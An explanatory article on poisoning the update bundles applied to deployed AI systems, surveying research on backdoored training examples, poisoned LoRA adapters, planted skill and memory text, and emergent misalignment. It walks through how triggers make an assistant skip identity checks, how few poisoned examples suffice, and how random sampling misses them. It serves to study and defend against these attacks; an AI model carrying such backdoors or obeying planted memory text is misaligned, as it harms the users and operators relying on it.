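# Learning Pack poisoning: how corrupted update bundles change deployed AI systems, and how to detect them

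## What is a Learning Pack, and what counts as poisoning one?

A Learning Pack is a bundle of data, weights, instructions or memory that an operator applies to a deployed AI system to change its behavior. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its responses. Some packs change the weights, while others change only the text the model reads as it works. Poisoning a pack means deliberately corrupting its contents so that the updated system behaves as an attacker wants.

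Learning Packs exist because most deployed models do not learn after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a developer usually trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and releases it, after which nothing users type changes the weights. Such a model has no information about software libraries released after its training, and it will keep making the same mistake however often a user corrects it. Operators therefore send updates, which gives anyone who can tamper with them a way to change the system.

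"Learning Pack" is not an established term, but several products are similar. Vercel's *Skill packs are now available on skills.sh* announces bundles of several skills that a user installs with one command and updates with another. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) loads to perform a kind of task. Soleri's *Creating Packs* describes a single installable unit that can combine knowledge entries, skills and scripts for a code editor. Leaxp, a small early-stage project, packages an agent's skills, knowledge and experience as portable files. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed but still untested design, with separate packs for connections to outside systems, specialist sub-agents,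 skills, and background material such as regulations and past incidents.

According to their makers, all these packs contain text and code but no training examples or weights. Those are distributed in other ways, such as through public datasets and repositories of pre-trained models. Researchers call attacks on training examples and weights data poisoning, model poisoning, or supply-chain attacks.

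In a hypothetical example, a company runs a help-desk assistant that answers employees' questions about passwords, laptops and software licences, and can also open tickets and reset accounts. Every Monday the assistant receives a Learning Pack containing 10,000 training examples, one adapter, three skills and a memory file.

### Four kinds of content

The 10,000 training examples are questions from past tickets, each with a good answer. They have no effect until the company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on this smaller set. After that, their influence is part of the model's weights, mixed with everything the model learned before.

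An adapter is a small set of added weights that modifies a model whose own weights stay fixed. The most common type is LoRA. Someone else has already trained the adapter, so it takes effect as soon as the operator attaches it. The operator receives a file of weights and may never see the training examples.

Skills and prompts change the assistant's instructions. The three in the Monday pack set out how to reset a password, replace a laptop and grant access to a shared drive. Anyone at the company can read them, an advantage over the adapter and the fine-tuned weights.

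The memory file changes the context, which is the text the model reads when it answers. The file holds notes such as the new address of the Lisbon office's remote-access server. Entries in a document store that the assistant searches before answering also change the context.

These differences matter most when something has gone wrong. An operator can delete a harmful document from a store, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly orders updates to agents by depth, from assets (memory, skills, tools and context) to the software that organises the agent's work to the model's parameters. It argues that deeper changes can influence more decisions and are harder to trace or reverse. An adapter doesn't fit this ordering neatly,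 because it consists of weights but the operator can detach it unless someone has merged it into the model. Depth is also a poor guide to damage, since one bad line in the password skill could let an attacker take over an account, while a bad adapter might only make the assistant rude.

### From collection to revision

A pack starts as tickets, employee ratings, public datasets, and trajectories, which are records of the steps, observations and outcome of each of an agent's tasks. Outside contributors have their best chance to poison a pack while this data is being collected. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, regards collection as typically the most exposed stage of training, because developers rely on sources they do not control. When a system learns from its users, they are contributors too. Hershkovitz cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose behaviour changed in real time as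 it interacted with the public in 2016. At the help desk, an employee could rate wrong answers as helpful, or close tickets with a false account of what solved the problem.

Distillation condenses this material. People select and label examples, and an evolver, usually a language model, turns trajectories into new or revised skills. An insider who labels data can corrupt it directly. An outsider's text can also survive distillation and look more legitimate afterwards, since an evolver may restate a stranger's suggestion as a company rule. Hershkovitz describes a related effect in ordinary data cleaning, where removing duplicates and standardising formats can erase irregularities that might have revealed tampering.

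At the packaging stage, someone trains the adapter, gathers the files and lists them in a manifest, which the publisher may sign. The main attackers to consider here are insiders with access to the build system and outsiders who have broken into it or into a software library it relies on. Files swapped at this stage bypass every check on the raw material. Insiders also have the advantage of knowing which checks come next.

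Once a pack is published on a server or public registry, an attacker who steals the publisher's account can replace it. The publisher may also be the attacker. MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes adversaries who release a sound component, wait for people to adopt it and then push out a malicious update. The method exploits people's habit of examining a component most closely when they first consider it. Some skills also reach users with other software. Flutter's *Package skills* explains how library developers can ship instructions for AI assistants with their code, and how a tool then searches a project's libraries for skills to install. Trusting a library's code then becomes nearly the same decision as trusting its instructions to an AI assistant.

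The operator installs the pack. Just before this step, a scanner usually inspects the pack and allows, flags or blocks it. An insider, or an attacker using a stolen administrator account, can bypass the scanner. Fatouros and colleagues separate installing a pack from enabling it. An operator may install a pack that would add tools or widen access, but cannot enable it without explicit approval, which the system logs.

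The assistant may write new notes to its own memory during use, which makes its users possible attackers even if nobody outside the company ever touched the pack. In the design by Fatouros and colleagues, a correction that an analyst has accepted still needs a countersignature before it enters memory, because such notes shape later reasoning.

Then people revise the pack. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) lists 46 ways in which users alter skills after adopting them. Users added a step to a procedure in 17.8 per cent of the branches (separate lines of development) in the study, connected a skill to an external system in 12.1 per cent, and relaxed a constraint in 9.2 per cent. These figures don't point to attacks, since people fit skills to their own needs. But a skill with a relaxed constraint differs from the version somebody reviewed, and an insider's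 deliberate loosening of a rule would look much the same. Revision also includes rollback, which returns the system to the version it had before an update. Meanwhile, the help desk's next batch of tickets already contains conversations that the last pack influenced, so corruption in one pack can enter the data used to build the next.

### Poisoning and its neighbours

The standard definition of poisoning is too narrow for Learning Packs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines poisoning attacks as attacks during the training stage. In data poisoning, the adversary inserts or modifies some of the training data, and in model poisoning, the adversary controls the model's parameters. This definition covers the Monday pack's examples and adapter, but not its skills and memory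 file, which the model reads without any training. Usage varies even within Hershkovitz's *Primer*, which gives a training-stage definition in its body and, in its summary, a wider one that includes the knowledge repositories AI systems consult.

The wider sense of poisoning suits packs better. In this sense, poisoning is the deliberate corruption of material that a system learns from or loads, so that its later behaviour changes. An attacker can reach all four kinds of content through the same delivery, and an operator who checked only the parts that involve training would leave half the pack unexamined.

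Widening the term brings it close to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them. Vassilev and colleagues attribute much of the problem to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Suppose an employee attaches a document to a ticket, and a sentence in it leads the assistant to give one wrong answer. That is prompt injection, and its effect ends with the session. If the assistant also saves the same sentence to its memory file, it is poisoning from then on, because the stored sentence carries the corruption into other people's sessions.

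Poisoning differs from ordinary malware because it works through the AI system's behaviour. A script in the laptop skill that copies files to a stranger's server does harm whether or not a model reads the instructions beside it. One pack can contain both malware and poisoning. The registry page for *pi-package-learnings* by firstpick (2026), a package that stores troubleshooting lessons for a coding agent, has a general warning that such packages can run code and influence what the agent does. A virus checker can help detect malicious code but is little help against poisoning.

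An honest but faulty update is harder to distinguish from poisoning, because the difference is one of intention. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns continuously from its users. People who object to its refusals usually turn out to have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less without anyone attacking it. Zhou and colleagues likewise note that an agent may retain a mistaken generalisation from a single local experience. An operator who finds the assistant skipping identity checks may be unable to tell whether the cause was an attack or an accident, and needs to repair it either way. Intention still matters for detection because, unlike an accidental fault, one planted by a competent attacker is designed to evade the operator's tests.

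### What the attacker wants

The crudest aim is to make the assistant worse at everything, which the research literature calls an availability attack. An attacker can do this by putting enough wrong answers among the 10,000 examples. Vassilev and colleagues judge such attacks usually detectable because they lower scores on ordinary performance measures.

Targeted errors affect only the cases an attacker chooses. The assistant might direct staff in one office to a false payroll page and answer every other question well. Overall accuracy barely changes, so tests for general degradation show little. Vassilev and colleagues rate targeted poisoning as very hard to defend against.

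A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present, such as a word, a phrase or a situation. For example, the help-desk assistant might ask for proof of identity before every account reset except when a ticket contains a certain product code. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a backdoor attacker must control both the training data and the later input. The later input is easy to control at a help desk that accepts tickets from anyone on the staff. A trigger can also be an event that the attacker does not cause. Hershkovitz discusses poison that lies dormant until a crisis or a particular operational setting activates it.

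Researchers developed these distinctions for trained models, but they also apply to text. For example, an exception buried in the eleventh paragraph of a skill is a backdoor. The usual measure of all these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. If the assistant skips the identity check in 87 of 100 test tickets that contain the product code, the rate is 87 per cent. Experimenters can compute this rate because they know the trigger, which operators usually don't.

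### The defender's question

Each Monday the company must decide whether to accept the new pack, given the current state of its system. Zhou and colleagues formalize this decision by writing an agent at round *t* as *Aₜ* = (*Sₜ*, *Hₜ*, *θₜ*), where *S* is its assets, *H* is the software architecture around the model and *θ* is the model's parameters. An update mechanism takes the current agent, a trajectory and some feedback, and proposes a candidate, *Ãₜ₊₁*. If the operator accepts the candidate, it becomes *Aₜ₊₁*; otherwise the agent stays as it was. In their survey, they examine whether accepted updates make the agent better at its work. A defender must also ask whether somebody shaped the proposal, which an attacker can do by influencing the trajectory or the feedback, without modifying the agent directly.

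The words "as it stands" are there because parts of a pack can be harmless alone but dangerous together. For example, a skill might send employees to the support address listed in the memory file. This is sensible until a later pack changes the address. A reviewer who looked only at the new memory file would see one plausible line of contact details.

The company's admission gate is the set of checks a pack must pass before it reaches the live system. The company may check the pack's provenance (the record of where its contents came from and what was done to them), read its files, or test the updated assistant. The gate may also stop harmless packs, and the share of these that a detector wrongly flags is its false-positive rate. At a rate of 5 per cent, a company with 52 harmless packs a year would hold up two or three of them, along with any repairs they contained.

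## How many poisoned examples does it take to change a model?

In published fine-tuning experiments, planting a backdoor took from a few dozen to about 1,000 poisoned examples. The number depended heavily on the behaviour the attacker wanted and surprisingly little on how many clean examples were in the training data. Poisoning without a trigger follows different patterns, and needing only a few examples doesn't by itself mean that an attacker could get them into a pack.

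### How one example moves the weights

Training consists of many small corrections. For each example, the training software compares the model's output with the answer in the example and computes a loss, a number that grows as the two diverge. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice the software averages over a batch of *B* examples at a time:

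*θ*ₙₑ𝓌 = *θ* − (*α*/*B*) · Σ ∇ℓ(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*; *θ*)

Here *θ* is the weights, *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are a question and its answer, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and *α* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. A poisoned example has the same weight in this sum as any other, so in a batch of 32 it contributes one thirty-second of one correction.

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 examples in the help desk's Monday pack show the assistant resetting an account without proof of identity, and all 100 contain a certain product code. The other reset examples show it asking for proof. If the model became laxer about every reset, its loss on these clean examples would rise, and their gradients would reverse the change. But if it becomes lax only when the code appears, its loss falls on the 100 poisoned examples without rising on the rest. No clean example contains the code, so none counteracts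 the association, which strengthens from batch to batch. For the same reason, the model stays accurate on ordinary tickets, and adding more clean tickets protects the company less than one would expect.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to teach a backdoor on their own. The same examples taught it reliably once the researchers mixed in clean ones with the same task and format. Their explanation is that the bad behaviour in the poisoned examples could belong to the trigger or to the whole task, and the clean examples show that it belongs to the trigger.

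### From spam filters to road signs

Poisoning research is older than language models. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an email filter that learned from its users' messages. They filled their poisoned emails with ordinary words, so a filter that trained on them as spam learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate email. Controlling 1 per cent of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. The attack was crude, and users would notice that their email had stopped arriving.

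BadNets, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, introduced backdoors to neural networks in 2017. They trained a classifier that normally recognised American road signs correctly but misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it had a particular sticker on it. The backdoor still did damage after they retrained the network for another task. Their attacker had far more power than the spammer because he trained the network himself and handed it to a customer.

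### What the classical bound covers

Theorists had started on the problem earlier still, and they measured the attacker's strength as a share of the data. Valiant introduced a model called malicious noise in 1985. Each training example is honest with probability 1 − *η*, and with probability *η* an adversary chooses both the input and its label. Kearns and Li then proved a limit: a learner can guarantee an error of at most *e* only if the corrupted share is below

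*η* = *e* / (1 + *e*)

For *e* = 0.01, the limit is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99 per cent. In 10,000 examples, that is 99.

The proof shows how an adversary can make the data look the same whichever of two rules is correct, a technique that *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) calls the method of induced distributions. Suppose the help desk's assistant must sort tickets into urgent and routine, and two possible rules disagree only on tickets from the Lisbon office, which make up 1 per cent of the total. An adversary forges 99 of the 10,000 examples, all of them Lisbon tickets marked routine. The 9,901 honest examples include about 99 Lisbon tickets, all marked urgent. With about equal numbers of each, the data would look the same if routine were the correct label and the urgent tickets were the forgeries. The learner can only guess which rule is correct,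 and if it guesses wrong, it will missort 1 per cent of all tickets.

According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), Kearns and Li also showed that a learner who picks a rule roughly consistent with the data can tolerate a corrupted share of the same order as *e*, so the limit is not far from what learners can achieve. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) shows that when learners may randomise their answers, their best achievable error at the same corrupted share is half as large, about 0.5 per cent in the Lisbon example.

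This bound isn't very informative about backdoors, because it concerns average error. Suppose the product code appears in one honest ticket in 100,000. An assistant that mishandles every such ticket adds only 0.001 percentage points to its error and can still meet a 1 per cent target. The company could instead require an error of 0.001 per cent, low enough to detect the backdoor, but then the formula allows only 0.1 bad examples in 10,000. The average also weights each kind of ticket by how often honest people send it, whereas an attacker can send the trigger as often as he likes.

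### Two hundred and fifty documents

Until recently, most experiments on language models also measured poison as a percentage of the training data. This suggested that large models were fairly safe from poisoning during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, because even 0.1 per cent of that text would be an enormous amount to forge.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of training data that is poisoned was the right measure. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each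 training set. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor was a simple one, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The result with 250 documents hardly changed with model size, although those documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's, a share more than 20 times smaller.

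They then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, poisoning between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the data. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the percentage. When batches were dense with poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of separate corrections, so some poisoned examples are wasted when many are put in one batch.

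The backdoor slowly weakened when the team continued training Pythia on clean text only. In another test, they trained Pythia in a way meant to imitate the safety training that commercial models receive, and attack success fell almost to zero. The headline figure is therefore a better guide to what pretraining can plant than to what would remain in a finished product.

### Fine-tuning, the closest case to a pack

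The fine-tuning experiments in the same paper are more relevant to a Learning Pack. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless trigger words followed them. They separately varied the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Each reported result is the median of five runs. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

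The backdoor was well hidden in one run. The model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it was absent. Given a false trigger that resembled the real one, it behaved normally 93 per cent of the time. On 100 easy science questions, the original model scored 95 per cent, a model fine-tuned on clean data 50 per cent, and the poisoned model 75 per cent. An operator choosing between the two fine-tuned models by these scores would have installed the poisoned one. The sample was small, though, and part of the drop from the original score came from the models explaining their answers when the test required a letter.

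The team repeated the work on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The backdoor that made the model switch to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80 per cent attack success, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9 per cent of the smallest set and 0.09 per cent of the largest. The harmful-request backdoor needed more examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on Llama, and the researchers couldn't explain why because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning.

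The number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant, but it did vary considerably with the learning rate. With 1,000 examples in the set, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80 per cent success from 20 to 90. Operators can therefore make poisoning harder by lowering the learning rate, although the model will usually learn the honest examples more slowly too. The size of the dataset had a very small effect. When the team fitted formulas to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed grew roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the size of the dataset. This function grows extremely slowly, but the team warns that other formulas would fit as well.

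A real attacker might also be unable to copy one part of the experimental design. For every poisoned example in the Llama experiments, the researchers added a clean one in which the model refused a harmful request that lacked the trigger. These pairs taught the model to limit the backdoor to requests containing the trigger. A ticket archive may happen to contain similar contrasts, such as the honest account resets in the Monday pack, but an attacker can't count on that.

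### Harder behaviours need more poison

The 2026 follow-up work mostly supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage, but it does not support 250 as a general figure.

*SilentCall* (2026) tests the setup closest to a help-desk agent. It studies a backdoor that makes an agent issue hidden tool calls, which means the model uses software when it shouldn't and doesn't show the user. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was fine-tuned 161 times, each time with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as a success if the attack worked at least 90 per cent of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the percentage of poisoned examples.

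Near the threshold, runs with identical data succeeded or failed depending on the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of examples. The training loss did not indicate which would happen. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model began to misbehave without the trigger, which *SilentCall* reports makes it easy to catch. This upper limit is far above the threshold in a pack of 10,000 examples, but in a pack of 1,500 the attacker would have little room between too few poisoned examples and too many.

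*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) is a more direct challenge. It tested whether 250 documents, the number that had worked for gibberish, could plant a backdoor in an agent's actions. The attack success rate was zero in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters after further rounds of training, even when each model had 32 attempts and only one had to succeed. With 0.1 per cent of the training data poisoned, a share hundreds of times larger, success on the same 32-attempt measure reached only 20 to 24 per cent after the later rounds. These runs used one seed each, so they are weak evidence about where the threshold lies.

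The two pretraining results are compatible. Producing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach a model, while choosing the wrong tool at a chosen moment is much harder. The later training may also have removed whatever the 250 documents taught, as it did in Souly and colleagues' own test on Pythia. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sensibly concludes that the 250-document result makes poisoning training data more plausible but does not prove that anyone could use it to teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. For a company whose assistant can reset accounts, the *SilentCall* figure of about 1,000 is probably the better guide, though it comes from one small model and one behaviour.

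### Why a count and a percentage give different impressions

Suppose an attacker places 250 poisoned examples in the Monday pack, which holds 10,000 examples. The experiments suggest that the backdoor would be nearly as strong if the pack held a million examples, even though the poisoned share would fall from 2.5 per cent to 0.025 per cent. However, nobody in these studies fine-tuned on a million examples.

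A percentage limit would therefore allow more unverified examples as the company grew. A limit of 1 per cent permits 100 unverified examples in the small pack and 10,000 in the large one. Even 100 is more than the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German.

However, a reviewer's chance of finding a poisoned example depends on the percentage of the pack that is poisoned. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 examples at random and, to be generous, would recognise a poisoned one on sight.

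| Examples in the pack | Share that 250 make up | Poisoned examples expected in a sample of 100 | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.025 | 98% |

The attacker doesn't need more poisoned examples for a larger pack, but the reviewer has to read more of it to have the same chance of catching the attack. In the million-example pack, the reviewer would have to read about 10,000 examples to match the chance in the small one.

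Percentages also depend on the unit. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) sets the amount of poison as a share of tokens, whereas most people would count documents. If the poisoned tickets are long and the clean ones short, 2.5 per cent of the tickets might be 10 per cent of the text.

An attacker who puts five poisoned examples in each weekly pack will have planted 250 after 50 weeks. If the company keeps all its old examples and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on the whole collection each time, they should act like 250 in one pack. If it fine-tunes last week's model on this week's examples only, the clean training in between may weaken the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with a long run of clean examples, attack success fell nearly to zero. But none of these experiments tested what happens when an attacker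 adds new poison every week.

### When narrow examples change behaviour broadly

A backdoor changes a model's behavior only when its trigger is present, but bad examples on one subject sometimes affect behavior on subjects the examples never mention. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and others first reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. A fuller account in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer contained a security flaw and no comment about it.

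The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it might reply that AI should enslave humans. The researchers repeatedly asked the model eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the coherent answers for harm. About 20 per cent were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what the developers intended, compared with none from the original model. For the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

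Comparison models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. They also tied the broad misbehaviour to a trigger word, so that the model seemed normal until that word appeared.

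In this case the percentage does seem to matter. Betley and colleagues cite later work by Wang and others in which the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure code, which would be 7,500 of the help desk's 10,000. The difference from backdoors may arise because no trigger sets the bad examples apart, so the gradients from clean examples directly oppose the change, and enough clean examples will prevent it. An outsider who slips a few hundred tickets into a mixed archive is therefore unlikely to cause emergent misalignment. A small specialised pack that comes entirely from one bad supplier could cause it, and so could a pack of careless answers with no attacker involved.

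Replications are mixed. Follow-up work listed in the *Nature* paper found the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share from 0 to 40.7 per cent. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Together, these results rule out a simple size threshold. The choice of training data probably explains some of the disagreement.

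They also disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually learn the intended task before they become misaligned, so stopping early avoids the problem in most cases and keeps over 90 per cent of the task performance. Betley and colleagues had looked at early stopping in a Qwen model and doubted that it would work. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an appendix of a replication study in which early stopping removed misalignment from one model but only suppressed its expression in another.

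Some of the measured effect may be an artifact of how it is measured. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples appeared to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the improvement came from a difference in answer length and disappeared when the lengths were matched. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes research in which the misalignment rate for identical answers changed substantially with a different judge or cut-off, and the usual score failed to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The phenomenon is real enough that several groups have produced it, but a single percentage from a single judge deserves little trust.

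### Medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, by replacing 0.001 per cent of the training tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

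The 0.001 per cent figure attracted headlines, but it is misleading because it sounds small. In a collection of 100 billion tokens it would be a million tokens, more than twice the text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. A 4.8 per cent increase in harmful answers is serious in a hospital, but it is a much weaker effect than that of a backdoor that works nine times in ten. Accurate medical text in the collection presumably weakened the effect, which it cannot do when a trigger is involved. The unchanged benchmark scores are more worrying, because many developers would have taken them as reassurance.

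### What the laboratory attacker controls

Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples at will, including both questions and answers, but does not run the training or alter the rest of the data. For pretraining this is fairly realistic, since anyone can publish on the web. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 40,000 of the 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M, a public dataset, for about $60. That is 0.01 per cent of the set. For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues mention that developers often buy data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but concede that the feasibility of this is less well studied.

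At the help desk, the difficulty of planting 250 poisoned examples depends on who the attacker is. An ordinary employee writes the tickets but not the support staff's answers, so he must get a bad answer accepted, and the example must then survive selection. If the company keeps one ticket in six, he needs to file about 1,500 to get 250 into the pack, and someone would surely notice. An assistant that learns from its own trajectories may give him an easier route. The person who assembles the pack has none of these difficulties and could add all 250 in an afternoon.

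*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes between outside attackers and malicious model builders. Most research on attacks and defences assumes an outsider who poisons at most 5 per cent of the data, because the builder would notice a larger share. A malicious builder can poison all of it, and a defence that worked at 5 per cent may not work at 60. A company that buys a finished pack from a stranger should consider that the builder may be the attacker.

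Researchers can also repeat an attack, training 161 models and checking which attempts worked. An outside attacker normally gets one training run, at a learning rate someone else chose, and has to try the trigger on the live assistant to find out whether the attack succeeded. The published thresholds are therefore somewhat optimistic for him.

The attacker may also target a part of the pack that requires no training. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, malicious text introduced during use is often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports an attack on document stores that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with five malicious documents for each targeted question. An employee who can't get 1,000 bad tickets into the Monday pack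 might still be able to add one line to its memory file.

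## Can a weight update carry a hidden behaviour, and do the weights reveal it?

A weight update can carry a hidden behaviour, and several detectors have identified such updates from the weights alone with few or no errors. Researchers got these results on adapters much like those they had used to calibrate the detectors. When the base model, the attack or the training method changed, accuracy sometimes fell to chance.

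This matters to the help desk because the adapter in its Monday pack arrives without the examples it was trained on. The company receives only a large file of numbers, with the effect of those examples spread across it.

### How LoRA changes a model

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. A layer of the model takes a list of numbers, *x*, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix *W*. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

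*y* = *Wx* + *BAx*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank, *r*, is usually small. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, an attention matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, *B* and *A* have 131,072 weights in total, less than 1 per cent as many, and training adjusts only these. The operator can later add *BA* to *W* permanently. The model then runs as fast as it did without the adapter, but nobody can inspect the adapter separately.

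A very small update can carry a conditional behaviour. At rank 1, *B* is a single column *b* and *A* is a single row *a*, so the layer's output changes by *b*(*a*·*x*), where *a*·*x* measures how closely the input matches the pattern *a*. Suppose the pattern matches the help desk's trigger, a product code, and almost nothing else. For ordinary tickets, *a*·*x* is close to zero and the model answers as before. For a ticket with the code, the layer adds a multiple of *b*, which pushes the model towards skipping the identity check. An adapter can therefore pass every ordinary test and still contain a backdoor, though in real adapters the backdoor is spread over many layers and directions.

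### A convenient carrier

An adapter for Llama-2-7B takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the full model (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*). Because adapters are so small, people trade them freely on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models. An attacker needs only a consumer graphics card to train one. A useful adapter then spreads without promotion because people recommend it for what it does well.

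Liu and colleagues tested whether a poisoned adapter would remain useful. They trained coding and maths adapters for Llama-2-7B, adding poisoned examples equal to 1 or 2 per cent of the ordinary ones. For the maths adapter, which had about 800 ordinary examples, that meant 8 to 16 poisoned ones. One backdoor made the model speak negatively of a particular politician, and another put a company's name into answers about a different company. The maths adapter with the company-name backdoor inserted the name in 92.5 per cent of the relevant answers, and a clean adapter never did. On a standard maths test, the poisoned adapter scored 0.299, compared with 0.302 for the clean adapter and 0.277 for the model without an adapter, so a customer who checked only its maths would have had no reason to reject it.

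An attacker can also add the hidden behaviour to a useful adapter that someone else made. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues combined the weights of a harmless maths adapter with those of a purely malicious one, without further training, and the company name appeared in 90 per cent of answers. So an adapter's good results may be the work of someone other than the person who last changed it.

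### Combining adapters and moving them

Operators often attach several adapters at once, and some move an adapter to a model it wasn't made for. In these experiments, both practices weakened the backdoors but did not remove them.

| Use of the poisoned adapter | Company name inserted, maths adapter | Company name inserted, coding adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, on Llama-2 | 92.5% | 85% |
| Combined with a clean adapter | 80% | 55% |
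| Moved to Llama-2-chat | 60% | 15% |

The method of combination partly explains the persistence. Liu and colleagues added the two adapters' matrices before multiplying them, which gives

(*B*₁ + *B*₂)(*A*₁ + *A*₂) = *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + *B*₁*A*₂ + *B*₂*A*₁

Both original updates, *B*₁*A*₁ and *B*₂*A*₂, are still there in full. Nobody trained the mixed products, and they may interfere with the backdoor. When moved to Llama-2-chat, a version of the model with safety training, the coding adapter lost its usefulness too and left the model slightly worse at coding than it was without an adapter. The maths adapter kept its skill and much of its backdoor. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests that each is based on only about 40 test questions, so small differences between them mean little.

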